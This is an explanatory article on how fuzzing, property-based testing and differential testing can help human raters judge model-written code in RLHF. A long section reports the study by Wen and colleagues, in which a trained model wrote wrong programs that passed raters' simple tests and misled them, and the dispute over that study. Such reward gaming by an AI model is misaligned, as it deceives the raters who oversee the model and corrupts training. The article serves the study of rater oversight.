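# Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing as aids for human code raters

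## What do code raters do, and what are the three tools?

Developers of large language models often have people judge a model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that people judge favourably. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the outputs are programs, code raters do the judging. Their ratings help only if they can tell a correct program from one that merely looks correct, which is hard to do by reading alone, especially in a few minutes. Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing are long-established software engineering methods for finding errors automatically. All three run a program on many generated inputs, and they differ mainly in how they check whether the program behaved correctly.

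### From a rating to a reward

A rater judges model outputs, and developers use those judgments to train or evaluate the model. Often the rater compares two answers to the same request and states which is better, and by how much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA collection with 8,857 such comparisons of code. Three to five people with work experience in software engineering rated each pair on a scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gave a reason in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not use language models. Besides the general guidelines, they had instructions specific to code, which were to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style.

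Wang and colleagues then dropped any pair that a rater had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Agreement on the remaining code was high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.897 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the filtering itself raises that figure, and raters can also agree because they all missed the same bug.

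Testing tools matter when a rater has to decide whether a program works, as raters do in some studies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with Python experience a programming problem, one model-written program and ten minutes. The students could write test cases and run the program on them. They then stated their confidence that it was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Testing tools don't help with comparisons that have little to do with correctness. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 annotators compared pairs of Python solutions that differed in a matter of taste, such as the number of comments, and three experts judged each pair.

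A training run produces far more outputs than people can rate, so developers train a reward model to predict what raters would think of an output. A common method gives every output a score r and adjusts the scores until 1/(1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B))) matches how often raters prefer output A to output B. The model under training, called the policy, then writes programs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

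Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct program, and determining it typically takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of raters, who are short of time and rely on shortcuts. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually the reward model's score. Developers derive the training reward from human ratings, so if raters tend to miss a certain kind of bug, a reward model that imitates them well will also score programs with that bug highly.

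A wrong approval, in which a rater accepts an incorrect program, thus does more damage than a wrong entry in a table. Suppose that raters approve a correct program with probability a and an incorrect one with probability f, and that approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. Being correct is then worth a - f to the policy on average. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.2 the difference is 0.7, and with f = 0.6 it shrinks to 0.3. (Papers report f as the human false positive rate.)

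The average also hides differences between kinds of error. To use invented numbers again, raters might approve 5% of programs that crash and 80% of programs that fail only in a rare case. A policy that replaces its crashes with rare-case faults would then gain almost as much reward as one that learns to write correct programs. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that when rewards come from automatic tests, an incorrect solution that passes receives too much reward, and training reinforces the incorrect behaviour. Training also penalises good work when a correct solution fails the tests.

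When a coding task comes with a test suite, developers can use the pass or fail result as the reward instead of human ratings. The Qwen Team report that this signal is widely regarded as the most reliable one for tasks drawn from real software repositories. They describe expert review as faithful to what users want and robust against gaming, but impossible to scale. The claim of robustness fits unhurried experts better than the raters studied by Wen and colleagues, who approved wrong programs more often after the model had gone through RLHF. Ratings presumably matter most when no adequate test suite exists, and in those cases the rater has to come up with the tests.

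### Inputs and oracles

Every software test combines an input, which makes the program do something, with an oracle, which decides whether the result is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from test activities (the tester's inputs and the program's responses) to true or false. "Partial" means that an oracle may have no answer for some test activities. The paper compares oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

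These definitions also apply to raters, since Barr and colleagues treat the human as the oracle of last resort. A wrong approval is a failure of soundness, and a false alarm, in which a tool reports a failure in a correct program, is a failure of completeness. They also note that researchers have automated producing inputs much more successfully than checking outputs, which explains much of the difference between the three tools.

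Consider a common programming exercise. The task text reads: given a list of intervals, each with a start and an end, merge all intervals that overlap and return the result. A model submits this Python program:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals, key=lambda p: p[0]):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end      # should be max(merged[-1][1], end)
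        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The program sorts the intervals by start and goes through them in order. When an interval overlaps the last block in the result, the program sets the block's end to that interval's end, but it should use the larger of the two ends.

A unit test checks one small piece of code, and a programmer who writes one by hand supplies a single input and a single oracle. The obvious test here uses the input [1,3],[2,6],[8,10] and checks that the output is [1,6],[8,10]. The faulty program passes because 6 is both the end of the later interval and the larger end. Given the nested intervals [1,10],[2,3], it returns [1,3] instead of [1,10]. The program can go wrong only when an interval ends before the block it joins. Someone who quickly makes up overlapping intervals is likely to stagger them and so miss the bug.

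David MacIver, who created the Python testing library Hypothesis, points out in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment magazine, 2019) that programmers write one concrete scenario to support a general claim about their software. If the test fails, the claim is false, but if it passes, the programmer has learnt little more than that this scenario works.

Full coverage, meaning that the tests have executed all of a program's lines or branches, does not make the obvious test sufficient either. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, calls statement coverage the simplest measure of how complete testing is, because code that never ran was never tested. But code that ran can still be wrong. The input [1,3],[2,6],[8,10] executes every line of the merge function and both branches of its condition, so a coverage report would show 100% even though the bug remains.

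The task text also does not specify whether touching intervals such as [1,2],[2,3] should merge. The program above merges them into [1,3] because its condition uses "<=", but a version with "<" would return both unchanged. A rater has no basis in the text for marking either behaviour as an error.

### The three tools

Fuzzing uses a generator, which is code that automatically produces test inputs, usually at random. The tool runs the program on one input after another and checks for crashes and hangs. Barr and colleagues call this kind of oracle implicit because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for; a crash is nearly always an error. Random lists of intervals would soon include a nested pair, for which the faulty merge function would return a well-formed but wrong list. The function would still pass, because it wouldn't crash or hang.

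Fuzzing began when one of its inventors logged on to his workstation over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line inserted stray characters that crashed ordinary programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports a deliberate test of the same effect. Streams of random characters were fed to 88 standard programs across seven versions of UNIX, and more than 24% of the programs crashed or hung. Miller had set the experiment as a project for his graduate class in autumn 1988, and the study appeared in a journal in December 1990. The paper describes its notion of correctness as coarse. According to UW-Madison's project page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program need not respond sensibly to the input and passes even if it quietly exits.

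Property-based testing generates inputs automatically and checks each output against a property, a general rule that must hold for every valid input and its output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as ∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)), where f is the program, X is the set of possible inputs, and P is the property. The precondition, pre, is the condition an input must meet for the program's behaviour to be specified. For the merge function, it would include the requirement that no interval ends before it starts. X is usually too large to enumerate, so the tool checks a sample and reports any counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

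For the merge function, one property is that every input interval must lie inside some output interval. The input [1,10],[2,3] is a counterexample, because the function returns [1,3], which does not contain [1,10]. A correct function satisfies this property whether or not it merges touching intervals, which the task text leaves open, so the test raises no false alarm on that point. But a property test detects only violations of that property. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function that loses some elements but still passes a test that its output is in order.

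Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced property-based testing for Haskell. The tester writes each property as a short function, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs unless the tester chooses another number. One example property is that reversing two joined lists gives the reversed second list followed by the reversed first list. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately swapped the order, a single random test was enough to refute the property. They also let the tester control how inputs are generated, because the effectiveness of random testing depends heavily on how often each kind of input occurs.

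Differential testing uses a second program for the same task, called a reference implementation, as its oracle. The tool runs both programs on the same input and reports any difference between their outputs. If the reference is a correct merge function, it returns [1,10] for the input [1,10],[2,3], while the program under test returns [1,3]. The tool reports this difference without anyone having to work out the right answer in advance or think of a rule.

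McKeeman developed differential testing at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run. His generators produced random C programs whose correct output no person could reasonably have predicted. He gave each program to several compilers and looked for disagreements, which used computing time in place of the human effort of predicting the output. Differential testing can also compare a program with an earlier release of itself. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of the same software on the same input.

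A difference is only a possible bug, as McKeeman stressed. The C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. Likewise, if the reference merge function keeps [1,2] and [2,3] apart and the program under test joins them, the tool will report a failure, and the rater will have to check the task text to see that it is a false alarm.

The methods overlap in practice. Naziri and colleagues studied a tool that uses a language model to write property-based tests, and ran it on ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. In these tests, 41% of the oracles, or checks on the output, compared it with the output of another run or another implementation, which is close to differential testing. Raters will probably find it more useful to distinguish the methods by what each requires of them. Fuzzing for crashes requires a generator and a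 harness, the code that starts the program and feeds it inputs. Property-based testing also requires a rule that every correct answer satisfies, and differential testing a second program that the rater has reason to trust.

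## How do raters err with only their own tests?

Without a generator, a property or a reference implementation, a rater can still read the program and try a few inputs by hand. Wen and colleagues measured how often raters working this way judge programs correctly. Raters approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from a model that had only imitated correct solutions, and 47.9% of the wrong programs from the same model after reinforcement learning. Critics have since disputed how realistic the reinforcement learning run was, which affects the 47.9% figure much more than the 29.6% figure.

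### The experiment

The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming exercises. Each has a description, a reference solution and on average 34 unit tests, which people wrote without a time limit. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests. This is only an approximation, since a program can pass them all and still have a fault.

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the APPS solutions to 2,148 problems, producing the initial model, and then ran reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

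The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, as ordinary RLHF requires, so they ran a pilot study to see how raters evaluated programs. Raters often wrote unit tests, on average 2.4 per program, and kept them simple, avoiding inputs such as large integers. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and to 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model passed.

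The faulty merge function from the previous section would earn a reward of 1, the same as a correct program, if the two simplest tests for that exercise contained no nested intervals. The reward would then not train the policy to fix the bug.

This substitute tracked real ratings fairly well. It correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another. Passing the full APPS test suite correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so raters' opinions followed two easy tests more closely than they followed correctness. But the researchers had modelled the reward on raters' habits, so a policy that did well on it was likely to do well with raters too. A reward model trained on thousands of real ratings might have responded to other things, such as comments or layout, and pushed the policy in another direction.

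Wen and colleagues hired 20 raters, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, some of whom had taken part in programming competitions. After each had rated ten programs for practice, the researchers dropped those who submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's or who rejected programs because their own tests had the wrong input format. This left ten raters. The rating interface blocked copying so that raters couldn't paste the program into a chatbot.

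The main study used 250 problems, and two models each wrote one program per problem. Raters had ten minutes per program, did not know which model had written it, and never saw the same problem twice. For 200 problems, the two programs were either both correct or both wrong, in balanced numbers. For the other 50, only one was correct. The researchers then reweighted the answers to estimate approval, correctness and rater error on the average mix of problems.

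Payment depended on accuracy and stated confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with probability p of being right could expect 1 + 8p dollars from claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p from claiming 75%. Full confidence pays better whenever p is above 1/6, so even a rater guessing at random between the two verdicts would expect to earn more by claiming it. The researchers say they designed the scheme to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The scheme paid the same for approving as for rejecting, so it gave no direct incentive to approve. But it may have led some doubtful raters to approve when they would otherwise have answered "unsure", which did not count as an approval.

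### What changed after training

Raters' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after reinforcement learning, while correctness barely increased. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems that both models got wrong, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Using only these problems meant that the comparison was between failed attempts at the same tasks.

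The student raters put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the initial model's. They spent 558 of a possible 600 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the initial model, and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones. They gave most of the additional wrong approvals at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

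The sample is small. Error rates rose for nine of the ten raters, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the 200 problems with matching outcomes split evenly, the wrong-approval figures come from about 100 programs per model. If those verdicts are independent, the 18.3-point increase has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Wrong approvals probably rose, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

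As a control, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a stricter reward, which a program earned only by passing every APPS test, and had people rate programs for 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, and wrong approvals rose much less. Raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The weak reward in the original run, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably explains most of the rise in wrong approvals.

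### Why the wrong programs looked right

Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model produced wrong programs that passed all of a rater's tests, usually three to five. One passed four tests, and its rater was 100% confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. For another problem, the two models' programs were about equally bad, passing 34.2% and 44.7% of the APPS tests. The initial model's program failed the rater's first test, while the trained model's program passed that test and two more.

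The raters' tests were not used in training. Wen and colleagues conclude that the policy may have learnt to predict and exploit the tests people write. Another possible, simpler explanation is that people in a hurry test small, ordinary inputs, so a program that handles those correctly will pass most of their tests, whichever they choose.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). Unreadable code makes raters depend on their own tests, which the trained model's programs tend to pass. In one example, the initial model's program was clearly structured, and the rater saw without running it that it failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program for the same problem had tangled control flow, so the rater resorted to testing it. It passed all three of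 the rater's tests and misled the rater, although it passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests. The initial model's program, which the rater rejected, passed 58.1%.

As a shortcut, raters also looked first for code likely to fail in unusual cases, such as a list index that could fall outside the list. In one problem, cinema tickets cost 25 roubles and each person in the queue pays with a 25, 50 or 100 rouble note. The program must decide whether the clerk, who starts with no money, can give everyone change. The initial model's program looked up the notes of the one or two people ahead in the queue without checking that those people existed, and the rater easily noticed this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it included such checks and passed all five of the rater's tests.

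Wen and colleagues say the initial program's fault would cause an out-of-bounds exception. In Python, however, an index of -1 refers to the last element of a list. For the first person in the queue, the program would usually read the last person's note and continue, which can produce a wrong answer without a crash. The rater was right to be suspicious, but often no crash would have confirmed the suspicion.

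The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the patterns and did not count how often each pattern occurred among the wrong approvals. Only the claim about readability is supported by measurements across many programs.

### The dispute over the training run

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the claim that this training run was standard, because they found faults in it that they believe inflated the effect.

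In the programming half, the code cut off every prompt after 384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Roughly a third of the task descriptions were longer than that, so the policy never saw how they ended. The code also limited the policy's answers to 384 tokens, which, according to Chandna and colleagues, may have rewarded denser programs that are harder for people to follow. A policy that sees only part of a task might also add complicated code to cover cases that the missing text could have mentioned. The trained model's programs could then have become less readable for reasons unrelated to misleading raters. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

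Their strongest evidence comes from the other half of the original study, in which the policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The code gave the policy only the beginning of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story.

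Chandna and colleagues reran this training with the full story available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. The original policy had stayed at around 50% accuracy, the same as guessing between two answers. The corrected one improved from 49% to 72%. For the critics, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

The critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs contradicts this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was hardly above chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The newer model or the different prompts must therefore have been enough to remove the effect. They did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

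They did not repeat the human study for either half, or rerun the reinforcement learning for programming. They checked that the published initial model solved about as many problems as the paper reported (35%), and measured how many task descriptions and sample solutions exceeded the limits. The programming result therefore has an identified weakness, but nobody in this exchange has shown that the result disappears once the weakness is fixed.

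The original authors replied that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to study what happens under flawed supervision. In programming, they meant to imitate raters who have little time to write tests. They had not instructed or trained the policy to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded deception, so they stand by the word "unintended". They also argued that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of these choices, even though its argument depends on the training being ordinary.

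The critics have the stronger argument that the run was not typical. A policy that cannot see the whole task is less likely to earn reward by solving it correctly, and a well-run training process would avoid that. But the control run is evidence that truncation does not fully explain the programming result. The control run probably used the same limits. If so, those limits did not prevent the policy from becoming more correct when the reward depended on correctness, and they did not cause a comparable rise in wrong approvals.

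Truncation during training also cannot explain why raters missed faults in the programs they reviewed. Selected students, with a tool for running code and about nine minutes per program, approved three in ten wrong programs from a model not yet trained to pass easy tests. When the wrong programs came from a model rewarded for passing two easy tests, the students approved almost half. A few simple, predictable tests are therefore a weak check. It is much less certain how far ordinary training would exploit that weakness, and a later section discusses this.

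### Newer measurements

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and were small even then. Current models solve far more problems of this kind, so raters will see fewer wrong programs, but the errors that remain may be harder to find. None of the more recent studies below measures how often raters under a time limit wrongly approve whole programs written by current models, but people make similar mistakes on the related tasks that these studies cover.

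In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code over several steps. In 71 cases, the agent's work contained a silent defect, one that produced no error message. In 23 of these, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example they already had or asking the agent to check its solution without saying what to look for. Even with output that revealed the defect, some participants failed to get it fixed.

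People may also disagree on the right verdict when they rate changes to existing software. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), raters had to discuss 34 code changes before reaching a consensus. A language model judging the study's changes wrongly accepted 22, including 14 of those 34. Such cases have no independent answer key like the APPS tests, so a measured error rate partly reflects how the raters settled their disagreements.

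*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw a short function that they could assume was correct and an assertion, a line of code that checks the function's output. They had to decide whether the assertion described the function correctly. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. The study is newer than the one by Wen and colleagues, but its material is not, because the assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

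One function returned the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. The incorrect assertion for it looked plausible but rejected the right answer when the first list contained a repeated element, as in [1,1,2] and [1,4]. Only 10% of participants who saw it recognised that it was wrong. Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither general programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. If that also holds for whole programs, hiring more experienced raters would help less than expected.

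People took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through a concrete input on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, they already doubted the assertion and used the input to confirm their suspicion. People mostly searched for a counterexample after they had noticed a problem, so a fault that looks plausible gives them little reason to search.

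## What does fuzzing find, and what does a run without failures prove?

Unlike the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, a fuzzer runs thousands of inputs whether or not anyone doubts the code, so it often reaches cases a rater would never try. But it reports only certain kinds of failure, usually crashes and hangs. If a run produces none, the rater can calculate an upper limit on how often the program crashes or hangs on inputs of that kind, but the run is not evidence that the program's answers are correct.

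### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The first fuzzers sent random characters to a program and ignored what happened inside it. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describe the coverage-guided method, which the tool AFL later made popular. It works in a loop:

1. The user supplies a few inputs (seeds), which form the initial pool.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool, typically favouring those whose earlier mutations reached new branches.
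3. It mutates this input at random, for instance by flipping bits, replacing bytes, or inserting and deleting blocks.
4. It runs the program on the result. Extra code inside the program records which branches execute.
5. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
6. If the input executed a branch that no input in the pool had executed, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input. Then it returns to step 2.

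The pool lets the fuzzer get past obstacles in stages. BZip2 compressed files, for example, begin with the letters BZh, which three random bytes match only once in about 17 million tries. If the program checks the letters one at a time, an input that begins with B reaches a new branch and enters the pool. The fuzzer then has to find only the second letter, and after that the third.

The faulty merge function has no such stages. The seed [1,3],[2,6],[8,10] already covers every branch. If a mutation then produced the nested pair [1,10],[2,3], the fuzzer would discard it because it causes neither a crash nor new coverage.

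### Generators that build valid inputs

Random changes to bytes ruin most inputs that have a strict structure. A compiler rejects nearly all randomly altered programs as malformed, so the fuzzer seldom tests the code behind those first checks. A generator written for the task avoids this by building valid inputs from random choices. For the merge function, three lines of Python are enough:

```python
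def random_intervals():
    n = random.randint(0, 6)
    return [sorted(random.sample(range(1, 101), 2)) for _ in range(n)]
```

The generator picks a list length from 0 to 6. For each interval it draws two different numbers from 1 to 100 and puts the smaller one first, so no interval ends before it starts.

Some generators are far more elaborate. Csmith generates entire C programs that avoid behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, and SQLancer generates queries that fit the tables of a given database. Vikram and Padhye point out that such generators regularly expose bugs that random mutation misses, even without coverage guidance. But they take a lot of work to write, and each suits only one kind of target.

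The two approaches can also be combined. In the Java tools JQF and Zest, the generator takes its random choices from a string of bytes. The fuzzer mutates the bytes, and the generator turns every mutated string into another valid input. But changing an early byte can alter everything that follows, so a small mutation may produce a completely different input.

Vikram and Padhye tested whether a good generator still needs coverage guidance. For seven Java libraries, including a JavaScript interpreter and a JSON parser, they compared human-written generators from earlier research with ones written by a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. In three-hour runs, guidance raised the branch coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average. It made no statistically significant difference to the coverage of the agent's generators for any library.

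Guidance achieved its largest gain, 229%, on a BZip2 decompressor whose human-written generator produced only random bytes. The agent's generator built valid BZip2 files from the start, so guidance could add little. But on a parser for compiled Java code, the agent's generators covered 54% fewer branches than the human-written one. They assembled each file byte by byte, and the parser often rejected the result.

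The experiment counted branches rather than bugs, so it doesn't show which generators find more bugs. Still, raters often see short programs with simple input formats. For these, a generator that produces inputs in the right format probably provides most of the benefit, and coverage guidance is helpful but not necessary.

### What SAFuzz found in model-written code

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) tested fuzzing on Java programs that a Qwen coding model had written for 96 problems from CSES, a collection of algorithmic exercises. Twelve prompts per problem gave 1,152 programs. Six prompts presented the task in ordinary ways, for instance with the examples first. The other six invited a particular fault, such as a slow algorithm or an integer type too small for the results. On the official CSES tests, 30% of the programs from the ordinary prompts failed, compared with 87% of those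 from the other six.

A language model also wrote the harnesses. It took input limits, such as a maximum list length of a million, from the task text and favoured inputs likely to strain the program. Each harness could check for crashes, timeouts, different outputs for the same input, and signs of integer overflow, such as a negative result from large positive numbers. If a harness didn't compile, the model received the error message and tried again.

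To save time, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the programs to predict which ones had bugs. SAFuzz skips programs with a low predicted risk and divides the fuzzing time among the rest according to their risk. The researchers evaluated SAFuzz on the other half, which had 336 wrong and 240 correct programs. They also ran ChatUniTest, which has a language model write unit tests, including expected outputs.

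| Method | Wrong programs detected | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with equal time for every program | 245 (72.9%) | 336.5 |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67.3%) | 141.3 |
| ChatUniTest | 163 (48.6%) | 68.6 |
| ChatUniTest, then SAFuzz on the remainder | 267 (79.5%) | 148.1 |

Equal-time fuzzing detected 245 of the 336 wrong programs (72.9%), the most of any single method, and took about 35 seconds per program. (The paper's text gives the rate as 81.9%, which doesn't match these counts or its table.) SAFuzz detected 19 fewer and took less than half the time.

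These rates are probably higher than fuzzing would achieve on a model's ordinary mistakes. About three quarters of the wrong programs came from the fault-inviting prompts, and several of those prompts asked for exactly the kinds of fault the harness checks for. The overflow check would also be useless for ordinary Python integers, which grow as needed.

Equal-time fuzzing also wrongly flagged about 43 of the 240 correct programs, if the reported accuracy of 76.7% covers all 576 programs. Yang and colleagues note that harnesses from an earlier tool often caused false crashes because they ignored the limits on inputs. Before rejecting a program, a rater would have to check that the task allows the input that made it fail.

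When the researchers varied the time per program from 2 to 90 seconds, the number of bugs found rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They say this is because fuzzing mostly exposes runtime failures and does little to check whether the program does what the task asks. The unit tests, which did check answers, added 41 wrong programs to SAFuzz's total.

### Reaching a bug and noticing it

The merge function makes this limit easy to calculate. Suppose a generator draws two intervals with four distinct endpoints, all uniformly at random, and call the endpoints a < b < c < d. There are three equally likely ways to pair them:

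- [a,b] and [c,d], which do not overlap
- [a,c] and [b,d], which are staggered
- [a,d] and [b,c], where the second is nested in the first

The faulty function handles the first two correctly and always gets the nested pair wrong. Each draw therefore has a 1/3 chance of reaching the bug, and the chance that 20 draws all miss it is (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003.

But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes never reports this bug, whether it tries 20 inputs or 20 million. The chance that a random input leads to a report is the chance that it reaches the bug multiplied by the chance that the oracle then rejects the result. More computing time allows more attempts to reach the bug, but the chance that the oracle rejects the result remains zero.

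*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that tools called sanitizers can also detect memory corruption. They do not detect a wrong list of intervals, which has to be checked against a property or a reference implementation.

### The limit after n passes

Let p be the probability that one input from the generator makes the program fail in a way that the oracle detects. If the inputs are independent, the probability that n inputs all pass is (1 - p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, 100 inputs all pass with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

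The upper limit on the failure rate p after n passing inputs is the solution to (1 - p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. The limit is about 3% after 100 passing inputs and about 0.03% after 10,000. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. This does not mean that the program is correct with 95% probability. Its failure rate could be zero or just below the limit.

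Valentin and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how many samples they need before concluding that programs from one model rarely disagree. Their formula is log(δ)/log(1 - ε), rounded up, where ε is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement and δ is the accepted risk of error. For a 1% rate and a 5% risk, it gives 299 samples.

A few passing tests prove very little by this standard. Even if a rater in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had run five independent random tests, five passes would have ruled out only failure rates above 45%.

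The limit applies only to the generator's input distribution. A program that merges intervals might crash whenever two intervals touch, as in [1,2],[2,3]. If the generator draws two intervals with endpoints from 1 to 10, about 12% of its inputs contain a touching pair, and the crash appears almost at once. With endpoints from 1 to 1,000,000, the share falls to about 1.3 in a million, and a run of 10,000 inputs on the same program has almost a 99% chance of finding nothing.

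Inputs that a generator can't produce don't count towards p. The three-line generator above never makes a list of seven intervals or an interval with a negative endpoint. A program could fail on all such inputs and still pass every test from this generator, however many are run.

A test run can estimate how often a program would fail in use only if its inputs resemble real use. Valentin and colleagues define a program's error rate relative to a generator meant to produce such inputs. A rater who wants to find bugs should instead make awkward cases, such as nested intervals, touching intervals and empty lists, much more common than they are in practice. The resulting p is a poor estimate of the failure rate that users would see.

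### Estimating what the next input would show

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for species. If an ecologist has caught many insect species exactly once, other species are probably still undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of catches to estimate the chance that the next catch is a new species. In fuzzing, the species can be branches and the catches are inputs. If five branches have each been reached by exactly one of 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of *The Fuzzing Book*, presents the estimator as a way to quantify the remaining risk after a run that found no vulnerability.

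Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that Good-Turing estimates the expected number of new branches or other code elements per input. This number is at least as large as the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input shows anything new. The discovery probability is in turn at least as large as the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a new bug.

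A single input can execute many new elements, so the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability may be far too high. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the first input executes 23 elements and the estimate is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their alternative estimate is the number of inputs that executed at least one element no other input reached, divided by the total number of inputs. In tests with the database SQLite, the actual discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate fell below that threshold after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after 356 minutes.

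The chance of finding a bug was much smaller than the chance of reaching new code. For four programs with known crashes, even the improved estimate was, on average, roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of a new crash. An overestimate is safe, but for a short program the 3/n limit is simpler and applies directly to failures. The count of branches seen only once remains a useful warning that the generator may still be reaching new code.

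A program can have a low Good-Turing estimate and still return wrong answers. Random intervals soon execute each branch of the faulty merge function many times, so the number of branches executed exactly once drops to zero, and so does the estimate. Yet a third of all random pairs still produce a wrong list. The estimate includes a bug only if the bug leads to new coverage or to a failure that the tool can detect.

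Good-Turing and the 3/n limit both assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it adds an input to the pool. After it finds its first input that starts with BZh, for example, its mutations may reach dozens of branches that were almost unreachable before. Counts from earlier in the run then make new discoveries look less likely than they are. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided runs.

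The existing corrections are inaccurate. Lee and Böhme compared three on eight programs. The first counts rare branches only since the latest addition to the pool, and its estimates were on average about 2,600 times too low. The second keeps separate counts for each input in the pool, and its estimates were about 70 times too high. The third is Lee and Böhme's improved version of the second, and its estimates were about 33 times too high. A rater who wants a defensible limit is therefore better off using a generator with fixed settings and independent draws. Coverage guidance can still help find crashes in a separate run.

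### What coverage tells a rater

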